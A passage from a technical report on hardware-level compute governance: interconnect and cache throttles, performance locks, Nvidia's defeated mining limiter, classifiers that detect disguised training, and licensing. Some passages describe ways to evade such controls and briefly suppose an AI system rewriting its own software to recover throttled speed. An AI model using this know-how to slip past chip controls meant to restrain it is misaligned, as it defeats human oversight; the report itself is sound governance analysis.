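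The limit is harder to work around in a larger run. Without any limit on links, training the trillion-parameter model with 10^26 operations on about 100,000 chips in 390 sets would take about 29 days, with 5.7 seconds of computing per step. One exchange under BIS's limit takes about 4,000 seconds, which adds an average of 8 seconds to each step if the sets exchange updates every 500 steps. The run would then take about ten weeks, or six if the chips computed during the exchanges. A single set working alone would need 31 years. If 390 sets can learn together as well as one, which nobody has shown, DiLoCo would reduce a practically complete block to a delay of a few weeks.

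### How many groups can learn together

The groups in DiLoCo learn less from the same text if their copies of the model drift too far apart. When two groups move a parameter in opposite directions, averaging cancels some of what each has learned. The copies have more time to drift when there are more steps between exchanges, and adding groups creates more differences to reconcile. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* describes a trade-off in which communicating less makes this averaging worse, and looks for better ways to combine the changes.

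Larger models do not seem to make the problem worse. Earlier work cited in the same study found that DiLoCo's results scale predictably with model size and can equal or beat those of ordinary training with the same amount of computing. The effect of using many more groups is less certain. Decoupled DiLoCo trained across four regions and the original experiments used eight groups, but a developer limited to sets of 256 chips would need hundreds of groups for a frontier run.

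The number of sets that can work together without a serious loss of quality largely determines how much a fixed set could still delay frontier training. The 31-year run would still take almost four years if only eight sets could work together, and about six months with 64. An authority could also make each set smaller, which would force the developer to use more sets for the same total computing power, but smaller sets would interfere more with inference on large models.

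The combined batch of all the sets should also stay within the critical batch size. With 390 sets sharing a batch of 38 million tokens, each would process about 97,000 tokens per step. Adding sets would shrink that share, so each set would spend less time computing per step, while each exchange would take about as long as before. Communication over the slow links would therefore take up a larger part of the run.

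### A full copy in every group

DiLoCo still requires every group of chips to have enough memory to hold and train a complete copy of the model. A group of 256 chips with 80 gigabytes each has room for the trillion-parameter model, but a group of eight such chips could train a model of at most 40 billion parameters. The outer optimiser also needs space for its momentum and for the parameters from the start of the round, although a server could keep these in ordinary memory.

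If the model does not fit in one set, exchanging updates less often does not reduce the traffic in intermediate results between the sets that share a copy. This gives Lucid's design some protection against DiLoCo, which assumes that each rack, or each group of racks with fast links, holds a whole copy of the model. The 60-trillion-parameter model in Lucid's example would occupy dozens of racks.

This protection applies only to models too large for a set. A developer might instead train a smaller model on more text, using the same amount of computing without exceeding any set's memory. That model would probably be somewhat worse than the best one possible with that amount of computing, but cheaper to run.

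Ansari counts distributed training among the main threats to controls on computing power. The evidence on link limits is strong at around 10 billion parameters but thin at the scale of frontier training, so an authority has little basis for choosing a threshold. Research on distributed training is also likely to continue with or without a throttle, because companies want to train across several data centres when one site may not have enough electricity or space. A limit that works today could therefore weaken even if nobody tries to evade it.

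## Limiting caches and memory inside the chip

Low-communication training helps an owner get around a limit on the links between chips, but it would not help against a limit inside each chip. A throttle could restrict a chip's caches or memory so that its arithmetic units spend more time waiting for data. Ma and Forzani, with Lauren Malek and David Wentzlaff, published the most detailed study of this approach in July 2026. They simulated ten such limits and designed circuits for four of them. They tested inference, not training, because they wanted to restrain an AI system while it is running.

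### Why a matrix multiplication needs the cache

The team used Accel-Sim, a program that simulates a GPU one clock cycle at a time, and set it up to resemble an A100. Most of the tests ran the matrix multiplication described at the start of this report, with 4,096 tokens for prefill and 128 for decode. They cut each resource to as little as one-eighth of its normal level, or made each delay up to eight times longer, and measured how much performance fell.

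The L2 cache matters because of how software divides the work. It splits the table of results into tiles and gives each core one tile at a time. Ma and Forzani used tiles of 128 rows and 128 columns. At each step, a core reads 128 numbers from each of the two input tables, which is 512 bytes in all, and performs 128 × 128 multiplications and as many additions:

2 × 128 × 128 ÷ 512 = 64 operations per byte

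The A100 needs to do about 200 operations per byte read from memory to keep its arithmetic units busy. Prefill reaches that level because many tiles use the same rows and columns, so the cores can get most of their data from the cache. If every read went to memory, prefill would do only 64 operations per byte and take at least three times as long (200 ÷ 64).

Decode depends much less on the size of the cache. With 128 tokens, the results are only one tile high, so each of the model's parameters is used to compute only one tile. The chip reads each parameter from memory once and does not need to keep it in the cache.

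### Four limiters and their circuits

The way limiter effectively shrinks the L2 cache. The cache consists of sets, and each memory address belongs to one set. In the simulated A100, each set has 16 places for data, called ways. The limiter closes some of the ways to new data. With two left open, the 40-megabyte cache effectively shrinks to 5 megabytes.

The cache has 40 banks, and each one stores a 16-bit mask for each of eight settings. That takes 16 × 8 × 40 = 5,120 flip-flops, circuits that hold one bit each. Ma and Forzani give this as the number per setting, but it already covers all eight. They also tried removing whole sets, but this changed which addresses had to share the same space, and performance did not fall steadily as they removed more sets.

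Chipmakers already sell features that divide a cache. Intel's Cache Allocation Technology restricts which ways (sections of the cache) a program can use, so that less important programs do not crowd out the data of urgent ones. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU splits a chip into isolated parts, each with its own cores, cache and memory. It is coarser than the way limiter and fixes the division in advance, whereas the way limiter could change the cache during a calculation. Both companies built these features for the people who run the machines, so an authority would need a version that an administrator could not undo.

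The delay limiter holds each request to the L2 cache for up to 1,600 extra ticks. Ma and Forzani give each bank an 11-bit counter and a 256-bit buffer, for a total of (11 + 256) × 40 = 10,680 flip-flops. This total is probably too low. A buffer that holds one request at a time would make the next one wait, which would reduce the flow of requests as well as delay them. That would slow prefill severely, but the simulated delay hardly affected it.

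To delay requests without reducing their rate, each bank would have to hold many at once. If one arrived every ten ticks, a bank would need room for 160 requests. Across the 40 banks, that is about 1.6 million bits, only about 0.5% of the cache's storage.

The response limiter lets each bank send data to the cores at most once every few ticks. A counter issues a credit at regular intervals, and each response uses one up. With intervals of up to eight ticks, the circuit needs (3 + 1 + 256) × 40 = 10,400 flip-flops.

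The port limiter restricts each core's shared memory, which has 32 banks that can each normally serve one request per clock cycle. The limiter divides the banks into groups and lets only one bank in each group respond. With groups of eight, the memory serves four requests per cycle instead of 32. The limiter needs some extra logic but no flip-flops.

Malek developed the port limiter in an undergraduate thesis that April. Malek's *The AI Kill Switch* (2026) describes a search for the most effective cuts in a simulated GPU, then a circuit design to reduce the number of available banks while the chip runs.

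By the team's figures, the four limiters together need 26,200 flip-flops, or about 650,000 transistors at roughly 25 per flip-flop, on a chip with 54 billion transistors. Each limiter can switch settings in one clock tick. The harder part would be persuading a manufacturer to include and test the limiters, and only new chips could have them.

### The effect on prefill and decode

The table shows how much each limit reduced performance at its strictest setting. The last column gives the selectivity for prefill over decode, so a figure below 1 means the limit slows decode more than prefill.

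| Limit | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 ways (chosen) | 80% | 3% | 4.9 |
| L2 delay (chosen) | 3% | 80% | 0.2 |
| L2 response rate (chosen) | 66% | 19% | 2.4 |
| Shared-memory ports (chosen) | 63% | 17% | 2.2 |
| L2 sets | 71% | 1% | 3.4 |
| On-chip network clock | 87% | 59% | 3.2 |
| L2 clock | 70% | 30% | 2.3 |
| Memory clock | 60% | 68% | 0.8 |
| Memory bandwidth | 34% | 51% | 0.7 |
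| Memory delay | 12% | 36% | 0.7 |

The way limiter made prefill take five times as long and decode only about 3% longer. This is much more selective than a core-clock cut, for which the selectivity estimated earlier was about 1.6 when a chip serves 128 users. The delay limiter had the opposite effect, slowing decode more than prefill, because prefill gives each core plenty of other work to do while it waits for data and decode does not.

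An authority could therefore use the way limiter against training and the delay limiter against a misbehaving agent, since agents rely mainly on decode. Limits on main memory are a poor choice against training because they slow decode more than prefill.

The way limiter would be hard to set to an intermediate level because it had little effect until the cut passed a certain depth, after which performance dropped. Performance fell more evenly under the response limiter, so an authority that wanted to halve prefill speed might prefer it even though it is less selective.

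Clock cuts were also effective. Slowing the on-chip network to one-eighth of its normal rate made prefill take 7.7 times as long, the largest effect in the study. Ma and Forzani still set clock cuts aside, arguing that these distinguish less between kinds of work. They suggested keeping them as a coarse option that could use the chip's existing clock and voltage controls.

Their results only partly support that decision. The memory clock is unselective, but the network clock separated prefill from decode better than two of the four limiters they chose, though it also removed 59% of decode performance. The team did not slow the core clock by itself, so their results are not directly comparable with the clock locks described earlier.

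### How fast the limits act

To measure how quickly a limit takes effect, the team ran prefill for about 130,000 ticks, until its speed had settled, and then applied the limit. With the port limiter, performance reached its new level within about 5,000 ticks and stayed within 15% of that level. With the response limiter, performance took 5,000 to 7,000 ticks to reach its new level and was slightly less steady.

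The way limiter took about 80,000 ticks to take effect, or about 57 microseconds at 1,410 MHz. The study's figure of about 50 milliseconds is nearly a thousand times too long. The limiter stops new data from entering the closed ways, but the cores can keep using the old data there until other data replaces it. Checking that an order is genuine would probably take longer than carrying it out.

These tests also make the exact size of the effects less certain. At the deepest settings, the chip completed about 1,000 instructions per tick under the port limiter and 1,600 under the way limiter, whereas in the earlier tests the way limiter had caused the larger loss. The 80% figure may therefore not apply to a cut made in the middle of a job.

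The team could not measure the delay limiter's response time in the same way. During decode, the cores kept issuing instructions at a similar rate, and most of the lost time came at the end, while the chip waited for a few last instructions. The evidence is therefore incomplete for the limiter that would be most useful against an agent.

### Combining two limits

Ma and Forzani also applied limits in pairs, each set to roughly halve performance on its own. If two such limits acted independently, the chip would keep about a quarter of its normal performance. Most pairs left more than that, because when one shortage is already slowing the chip, a second slows it little further.

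A few pairs of limits reinforced each other. In prefill, closing cache ways sent more requests to main memory, so a longer memory delay or a slower memory clock had a greater effect. In decode, the pair was a slower memory clock and a narrower connection to memory. Both cut the amount of data that arrives each second, and requests piled up.

The study's formula for scoring the pairs has the wrong sign if its terms stand for performance, as the study states. The formula would give a negative score to a pair that slows the chip more than expected, but the text describes such pairs as positive. The explanations based on memory traffic support the text.

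Each reinforcing pair the team describes includes at least one limit on main memory, but none of the four chosen limiters restricts main memory. A manufacturer would therefore have to add a main-memory limit to use any of these pairs.

### Other programs on a throttled chip

The team tested selectivity more broadly with six programs from CUDA Samples, Nvidia's collection of example code for programmers. The programs covered scientific computing, graphics and data-format conversion. All four limiters slowed them far less than the language-model work, except that the port limiter also slowed FDTD3d, which relies on shared memory to repeatedly update each point of a three-dimensional grid from its neighbours.

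For comparison, the team switched off some of the chip's cores, which slowed nearly every program along with prefill. A more precise limit on arithmetic might do better, but Ma and Forzani rejected it because it would require redesigning the inside of each core. They did not try slower clocks on the six programs, so they have no direct evidence outside language models for their view that slowing clocks is less selective.

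The six programs are weak evidence about lawful computing in general because they are short examples run at their default sizes, and some may need little cache only because they handle little data. FDTD3d also does the kind of calculation that many physical simulations use. Scientific programs that multiply large matrices would presumably slow as much as prefill, since they do nearly the same work on the chip.

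The limiters also differ in how they affect other jobs sharing the chip. With performance cut by about half, the port limiter put almost no extra load on the caches or main memory. An authority could in principle apply it to some cores and let the others run normally. The way limiter increased traffic to main memory, which could slow other jobs that depend on that memory. For decode, the delay limiter had the fewest side effects.

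### Three whole models

Two multiplications are only a small part of what a language model does, so the team also estimated running times for DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. For each model, it simulated the main multiplications and the attention step, in which the model relates each token to earlier ones, and added up their running times. The prefill simulation used one prompt of 4,096 tokens, and the decode simulation used 128 requests, each with up to 4,096 tokens of earlier text.

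The four limiters had similar effects on all three models. The delay limiter slowed attention in decode much less than it slowed the multiplications, but attention took only a small part of the total time.

These results are sums of separate calculations, although Ma and Forzani call them "end-to-end". The sums leave out minor operations and any effects between one calculation and the next. For the longest prefill calculations, the team simulated the first two billion instructions and scaled up the result, a method it found accurate to within 5%. None of the simulations included communication between chips, although DeepSeek-V3 is far too large for one A100.

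The team also appears to have treated V3 as if it had no experts. Most of V3's layers have 256 experts, and each token goes to eight of them. A prompt of 4,096 tokens would give each expert an average of 128 tokens, the same number as in the decode test. With that few tokens, the way limiter has little effect. A busy service would process several prompts together, and training would send each expert tokens from many chips, so both would be more vulnerable than a single prompt. Even so, the 80% loss in prefill may overstate the effect on mixture-of-experts models.

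### From prefill to training

No one has tested these limiters on a training run. They would probably have a similar effect there, because most of training's arithmetic consists of large multiplications like those in prefill. For each multiplication in the forward pass, training performs two more of about the same size in the backward pass. But training also updates the parameters and exchanges data between chips, and both depend much less on the cache.

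Suppose the large multiplications take up 80% of a training step and the way limiter slows them fivefold, while the rest takes as long as before. The step would take:

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 = 4.2 times as long

The 29-day run on 100,000 H100s would then last about four months. As with a clock throttle, the owner could make up the difference with 4.2 times as many chips. Any limit on the links would also have less effect because the chips would be slower.

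The way limiter would also slow inference, because inference includes prefill. A request that normally spends a quarter of its time on prefill would take about twice as long (0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1.03 = 2.0). The answer-writing stage of reinforcement learning would hardly slow.

The results also depend on the chip. Ma and Forzani expect the same general pattern on later GPUs, which still rely on an L2 cache and shared memory, but say the order of the limiters might change. Nobody has yet built the limiters into a real chip. On a physical A100, the team measured only how heavily unthrottled multiplications used the chip's parts.

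### Could better software recover the speed?

An owner, or an AI system able to modify its own software, would have a strong incentive to rewrite programs for a throttled chip. Ma and Forzani argue that this would achieve little because the simulated programs already use Stream-K and FlashAttention, two efficient methods for multiplication and attention. They say these methods adapt automatically, leaving little room for improvement.

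*Stream-K* (Osama, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that adapts how work is split so that a chip's cores share it evenly. The method does not adapt to a smaller cache. *GPU Load Balancing* (2022) gives an example with nine tiles and four cores. If each core takes whole tiles, the job needs three rounds and three of the cores are idle in the last one, so the chip reaches at most 75% of its speed. Stream-K instead gives each core the equivalent of two and a quarter tiles, so all four finish together.

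On A100s, this made some multiplications up to 14 times faster than the ordinary method with tiles of the same size. Those gains came from keeping the cores busy, so they provide little evidence about how well software could adapt to less cache.

A programmer could also use tiles of 256 by 128, which would need a quarter less data from the cache for the same arithmetic. If the response limiter slows prefill only by restricting that data flow, the slowdown would fall from about 2.9 times to 2.2 times. Larger tiles need more storage inside each core, which limits their size.

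The order in which the cores process the tiles matters too. If 100 cores worked roughly in step on a ten-by-ten block of tiles, they would share enough data for each byte from main memory to support 640 operations, well above the 200 that the A100 needs. If the cores read the tables in slices 32 numbers deep, each slice would take up about 160 kilobytes, far less than the five megabytes left by the deepest cut.

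By this estimate, prefill should run at close to full speed with an eighth of the cache, but in the simulation it lost 80% of its speed. Some of that loss probably came from having only two ways open, because addresses that share a set then push out each other's data even when there is room elsewhere in the cache. Cores also drift out of step. A programmer might reduce both problems by rearranging the data and making the cores wait for each other, but how much speed that would recover is unknown.

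An operator could also weaken the delay limiter by serving more requests at once, which increases the number of tokens processed together. The team varied this number from 128 to 4,096 and found that the delay limiter worked best on small batches, while the other three limiters worked best on large ones. The pattern reversed between 512 and 1,024 tokens.

A developer could likewise weaken the way limiter by feeding a long text through the model in pieces of 512 tokens. By the formula at the start of this report, a batch of that size still performs about 440 operations per byte, so the A100's memory could keep up. An authority might respond by using two limiters together, but the delay limiter would then slow the decode that the authority wanted to spare.

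The claim that software could recover little is therefore unproven. Ma and Forzani argue for it but did not test it by retuning the programs for each cut, which would be fairly simple. Until someone runs that experiment, the 80% loss is best read as the effect on an owner who has not yet adapted their software.

### Chips that run slowly without a key

The Princeton limiters leave a chip at full speed until an order arrives. Hardware-security researchers have worked on the reverse, called performance locking, in which a chip runs slowly unless it has the right secret key. The original motive was commercial, since a company could make one design and charge more for the fast version. Intel once charged customers $50 to unlock an extra megabyte of cache and another performance feature on some processors. It used a software activation code, which was not tamper-proof.

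*Towards Provably-Secure Performance Locking* (Zaman, Sengupta and colleagues, 2018) moved the lock into the circuits. The lock checks the key whenever a chosen pattern of about 80 bits, which appears in a common instruction, reaches a locked part of the processor. If the key is wrong, the lock stalls the processor for 1,000 or 2,000 ticks. Otherwise, work continues normally.

The lock was tested in simulation on FabScalar, an open-source processor design, with six standard programs. With the longer stall, a wrong key cut the number of instructions completed per clock cycle by an average of 77%, 63% or 60%, depending on which part of the processor was locked. The right key caused no loss. Locking all three parts made the processor 0.6% larger and increased its power use by 0.2%.

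The slowdown varied widely between programs around these averages. One program lost only 1.3% of its speed because the trigger pattern came up 46 times in ten million instructions. A lock of this kind slows whichever programs happen to use the chosen instruction often.

Zaman and colleagues considered using voltage and clock controls instead but rejected them as insecure, because an attacker could raise the settings. They assumed an attacker who has worked out the chip's full circuit diagram and owns an unlocked chip for comparison. The best-known attack looks for inputs on which different keys would give different results, tries them on the unlocked chip and discards the keys whose results don't match. Against this lock, each trial normally rules out only one key, so finding an 80-bit key would take about 2^79 trials on average.

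That calculation assumes the attacker knows nothing about which pattern triggers the lock. But the correct key is the trigger pattern itself, and the designers deliberately picked patterns that occur often. An attacker could start with the most common instructions, or look for those that come just before a long stall.

Zuzak and Srivastava's *Memory Locking* shows how much such a shortcut can help. It describes attacks on locks in the instruction-decoding circuits of two older processor designs. These locks made the circuits give wrong results rather than slowing them down, though some used a closely related method. On one design, a full search took 41 hours, but considering only valid instructions produced a working key in about a hundredth of a second.

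Zuzak and Srivastava proposed locking a processor's on-chip memory. With the wrong key, small added circuits disturb the electrical signals that read and write each bit, so the memory makes errors. This may deter chip copying, but it is no use as a throttle, because a throttled chip must still give correct answers.

Later work brought performance locking closer to real hardware. Koushanfar, Rajendran and colleagues (2021) added a lock to a small processor and ran it on a reprogrammable chip. Their report for the US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA, *A Cross-Layer Framework for Cost-Effective Intellectual Property (IP) Protection*, also described how attackers had broken most earlier locks, often by finding the protective circuit and removing it. Zaman and colleagues had acknowledged a similar risk, that chip-layout software might leave visible traces of the lock.

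Later research gives little reason to rely on an 80-bit pattern check. *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (2026) describes attacks that extract keys from this family of locks by examining the circuit, without an unlocked chip. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) reports that existing attacks broke several recent locks with little computation, and concludes that locks without proper cryptography have already been broken or will be.

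Even a lock with strong cryptography depends on its key staying secret inside the chip. In *Keynote*, a survey of the field, Chakraborty, Jayasankaran and colleagues (2019) note that researchers normally assume an attacker cannot probe the chip and read the key. Ma and Forzani similarly assume that nobody can alter the chip's circuits. These assumptions are reasonable if the attacker is an AI agent confined to software, but much less so if it is a state with its own chip laboratories.

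## Throttles that recognise a workload

The cache limits that Ma and Forzani simulated slow prefill more than most other work because prefill relies heavily on the cache. The chip needs no information about what it is running. A chip could instead identify its work first and slow down only for work that an authority wants to restrict. This could be much more selective, since a chip that made no mistakes would leave all other work at full speed. But it gives the owner a new way to escape the throttle, because the owner may be able to disguise a training run as other work, even though the run cannot do without arithmetic.

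### Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining

In 2021, Nvidia began selling a graphics card that throttled one workload, mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners earned Ethereum by having computers repeat a calculation called a hash as fast as possible. They were buying graphics cards faster than Nvidia could supply them, which left few for gamers. Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced that software for the new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half, and that Nvidia would sell miners a separate line of chips.

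Nvidia also had a commercial motive. Smith (2021) pointed out in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle* that the mining chips sold for higher prices. Keeping ordinary cards away from miners would also prevent a glut of second-hand cards when mining became unprofitable.

Nvidia presented the limit as hard to remove. Bryan Del Rizzo, an Nvidia public relations director, described a "secure handshake" between the driver, the card's silicon and its firmware, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Clarifies That GeForce RTX Cryptocurrency Mining Limiter Goes beyond Drivers*. The card went on sale on 25 February 2021. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia released a developer driver that lacked part of the limit, and some owners could mine at full speed.

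Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explained that the company could not undo the mistake because the cards checked drivers for Nvidia's digital signature, and this driver was signed and had no expiry date. The damage was limited because the driver ran only on Windows, while most industrial miners used Linux.

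In May 2021 Nvidia began shipping a revised RTX 3060 with firmware that would not work with older drivers. Nvidia also extended its hash-rate limit to new RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, labelled "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that cards people already owned kept their full speed.

The revised limit worked well at first. TechPowerUp (2021) reported that an RTX 3060 mined at about 21 million hashes a second from the start, whereas the earlier version started at 40 million and then slowed. Games ran as fast as before. Puget Systems, a workstation maker, compared RTX 3070 cards with and without the limit and found no meaningful difference in video editing, rendering or building 3D models from photographs, according to CGDirector's *Do Nvidia’s LHR “Lite Hash Rate” GPUs Perform Worse?*. Mining took about twice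 as long while the other work tested was unaffected, so the limit's selectivity was about two.

Miners recovered the lost speed in stages:

- On 15 August 2021, TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) reported that new mining software had raised the speed from 50% to between 68% and 70% of the full rate.
- On 7 May 2022, the mining company NiceHash announced a complete defeat on most of the cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). An RTX 3080 Ti that had managed 77 million hashes a second reached 108 to 110 million in a test for Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*.
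- Two cards with a newer version of the limit held out for 12 more days. On 19 May, TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022) reported that NiceHash had restored 90% of their performance.

Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022, so the limit lost its purpose. Nvidia removed it in a new driver the following month without mentioning the change in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). PC Gamer confirmed the removal by mining a related currency on an RTX 3080 Ti, whose speed rose from 75 to 103 million hashes a second (*Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, 2022).

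The revised limit therefore held fully for less than three months and partly for almost a year. That might be long enough to delay a particular training run, but AI chips stay in use for years. Their owners would also have more to gain from defeating a throttle than RTX 3060 owners did. Smith estimated that an unthrottled RTX 3060 could earn about $5 a day, while an H800 would rent for $48 a day at the $2 an hour DeepSeek assumed. At that price, halving the speed of 10,000 H800s would cost their owner about $240,000 a day.

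### Why training is harder to recognise than mining

Ethereum mining was unusually easy to recognise. Every miner had to run the same algorithm, because the network would have rejected the results of any other. As Smith noted, the algorithm's speed depended on memory bandwidth, and it read from memory almost entirely at random, unlike games and most other computing. Nvidia had to recognise only this one pattern, and miners could still mine many other currencies at full speed.

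Training has no fixed algorithm. Developers regularly change the design of their models, the numerical precision, the batch size and the way they divide work among chips. Most of the arithmetic in training is the multiplication of large matrices, which prefill and many scientific programs also use.

Training still differs from inference in having a backward pass and parameter updates. In a large training run, thousands of chips also alternate between computing and exchanging updates, so their power use rises and falls together. A detector has to find these signs in the readings available to it.

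Even a perfect detector would leave the answer-writing stage of reinforcement learning at full speed, because that stage is inference.

### The 95% result

The best-known evidence that software can recognise training is a reported accuracy of 95%. According to Ansari, classifiers identified AI training with that accuracy across ten model architectures, using readings that include power and network traffic. Ansari cites *Governing Through the Cloud*, in which Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) instead describe the classifiers as distinguishing AI workloads across ten architectures.

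In the original experiment, a classifier had to identify which neural network a job was training. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, used records of 3,430 jobs from the MIT Supercloud, a research computing cluster. The jobs cover ten kinds of neural network, divided into 26 classes. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) had released the records in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, which describes all of them as AI training jobs. The experiment therefore did not separate training from inference, or AI from other computing, and an authority would need to do both.

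The classifier received seven readings from each GPU, covering its activity, memory, temperature and power, but none from the network. The best versions classified workloads correctly more than 95% of the time, in tests where nobody tried to disguise a workload.

Even for that task, the figure may be too high. Many jobs ran on several GPUs, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 records. Weiss and colleagues describe splitting the records at random into training and test sets, but do not mention keeping each job's records together. If they did not, the classifier was often tested on one GPU's record of a job after being trained on another GPU's record of the same job.

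### Classifiers tested against deception

In April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion. Three studies have done so since.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine models of Nvidia GPU. The workloads included training, inference, scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Software read nine of the chip's built-in counters once a second, such as power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. These counters do not reveal a model's parameters or data. Rahman and Tajdari classified the runs with a random forest, which combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees.

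The classifier was right about 98.2% of the time, catching 98.9% of training workloads and wrongly flagging 3.06% of others. On undisguised workloads, a classifier trained on data from eight of the nine GPU models was more than 99% accurate on the ninth.

Rahman and Tajdari then alternated between improving the classifier and inventing ways to disguise training, 20 families in all. The classifier detected nearly every disguise it had been trained on. New disguises are a better test, and it detected 92.2% of those on average. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest ones, which came from an evader who could examine the previous classifier's inner workings. Disguised training on several GPUs was easier to detect, at a rate of at least 99.6%, though no test used more than eight GPUs.

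Energy use alone may not distinguish training from inference. Some argue that it can, because training takes about three times as much computing per token. But a power reading does not show how many tokens the chip processed, so an inference server that handles three times as many tokens could use as much energy as a training run.

All these results also assume that the readings are genuine. A cloud company monitoring its customers' jobs can rely on the counters because the customers do not control them, but someone who owns the chips could report false values unless the hardware prevented it.

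An external sensor avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and measured the current 10 million times a second. From five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The parameter update was the clearest sign of training, because it is limited by memory and draws less power than the steps around it.

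Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises, which reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. They tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, and 48% to 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power during an update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. But they wrote that rule with this disguise in mind, so the result does not show how well they would detect a new one.

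Putting a probe on every chip would be a large undertaking. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked whether a single meter could detect training across a whole facility. A large training run's power use typically rises and falls about once a second, as the chips compute and then exchange updates. The length of this cycle drifts, so the team adapted a sonar method that tracks a signal as its frequency changes. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and needed only two meter readings a second.

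The team also simulated eight ways of hiding the cycle. Most barely helped, but the best hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Combining the evidence from a whole day still exposed 87% of those runs, with false alarms for about one honest facility in a thousand. When the team trained a 30-million-parameter model with this disguise, the model needed 93% more computing to learn as much, or 81% more after careful tuning. Nobody has measured this overhead on a large model.

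The simulations are weaker evidence than the tests on real chips, especially for false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues had to invent their own model of how inference uses power and have not checked it against a working data centre. They acknowledge that some honest inference may also have a regular cycle, for example on servers that only do prefill or process queries in bulk. Equipment that smooths a data centre's power use for the grid could also hide training from the meter, although a second meter closer to the chips would solve that.

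Network readings have received less attention. Sarbakysh and Moskvin found a very large difference in traffic between training and inference, but they were looking for a safe limit and did not build a classifier. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies start with billing records, because a customer who rents many chips joined by a fast network probably intends to train something large. Customers could also declare their workloads in advance. The company would then only have to check whether the readings fit the declaration.

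### A small error rate in a large fleet

The effect of a 3% false-positive rate depends on how rare forbidden training is. Suppose 100,000 chips all carry Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which catches 98.9% of training and wrongly flags 3.06% of other work. The table shows what happens if nobody disguises their workload.

| Chips doing forbidden training | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged chips that are training |
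|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,890 | 2,754 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 3,029 | 25% |
| 100 | 99 | 3,057 | 3% |

If 1,000 chips were breaking the rules, three out of four flagged chips would be doing lawful work. If a disguise cut detection to 43%, the share would rise to seven out of eight. In the study, 97% of what the classifier flagged was training, but only because training made up about 62% of the runs.

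If the classifier made a decision every 30 seconds, a chip doing lawful work would also face 2,880 decisions and an average of 88 false alarms a day. Most of the false alarms would probably fall on users whose work resembles training, because that work would set off the classifier repeatedly.

An authority could reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence, as Kimpson and colleagues did when they combined a day of readings. A day's delay would matter little in a 29-day training run. Even with a day of readings, an authority that made a new judgement of 1,000 honest facilities every day would wrongly accuse about one a day.

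### Connecting a detector to a throttle

Rahman and Tajdari suggest that classifiers could trigger hardware limits automatically, but none of the three studies connected a detector to a throttle. The published error rates allow a rough estimate of the result. If a chip drops to a tenth of its speed whenever the classifier flags it, and this happens for a share p of the time, a job takes this many times as long:

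1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/10)

Undisguised training (p = 0.989) would take 9.1 times as long, and other work (p = 0.0306) would take 1.03 times as long. The selectivity would be nearly 9, compared with 4.9 for the best cache limit. If a disguise reduced p to 0.43, training would take only 1.6 times as long, plus any time the disguise added, and most of the advantage over a simple clock limit would disappear.

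The estimate for lawful work applies to chips that work alone. When 72 chips serve one model together, they all wait if the classifier slows any of them. If the classifier's errors on each chip were independent, at least one chip would be running slowly 89% of the time, and the model would take about five times as long. Chips doing the same job would tend to be flagged at the same time, so the real delay would probably be smaller. A manufacturer could avoid most of it by making one throttling decision for the whole group.

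A throttle would also change the readings that triggered it. Kimpson and colleagues searched for cycles that repeat between 0.3 and 1.7 times a second. If a throttle slowed a run tenfold, a cycle that repeated once a second would repeat only 0.1 times a second, which is below that range. The detector would then find nothing, the chips would return to full speed, and the throttle would be triggered again. A designer would have to keep the throttle on for a set time or train the detector to recognise throttled training.

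The external probe and the facility meter have no direct connection to a chip's controls, so an authority that relied on them would have to send the chips an order or stop renewing their licences. A throttle controlled by licences needs no detector. Petrie judged in 2024 that firmware for licensing chips would probably be simpler to build than Nvidia's mining limit, because it would not have to tell one kind of work from another.

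## Licences, remote orders and resistance to tampering

Licensing avoids the problem of recognising training, but it fails if an owner can forge a licence, use one twice or remove the check.

### Why designers prefer permission to orders

An authority could throttle a chip by sending it a signed order. The signature would let the chip reject orders from anyone else, but it would not ensure that the order arrived. A smuggler can keep the chip offline or in a room that blocks radio signals, and a lawful owner who controls the network can discard the message. If the authority asked chips to acknowledge their orders, it would learn which chips had not replied, but not whether those chips were running, broken or in storage.

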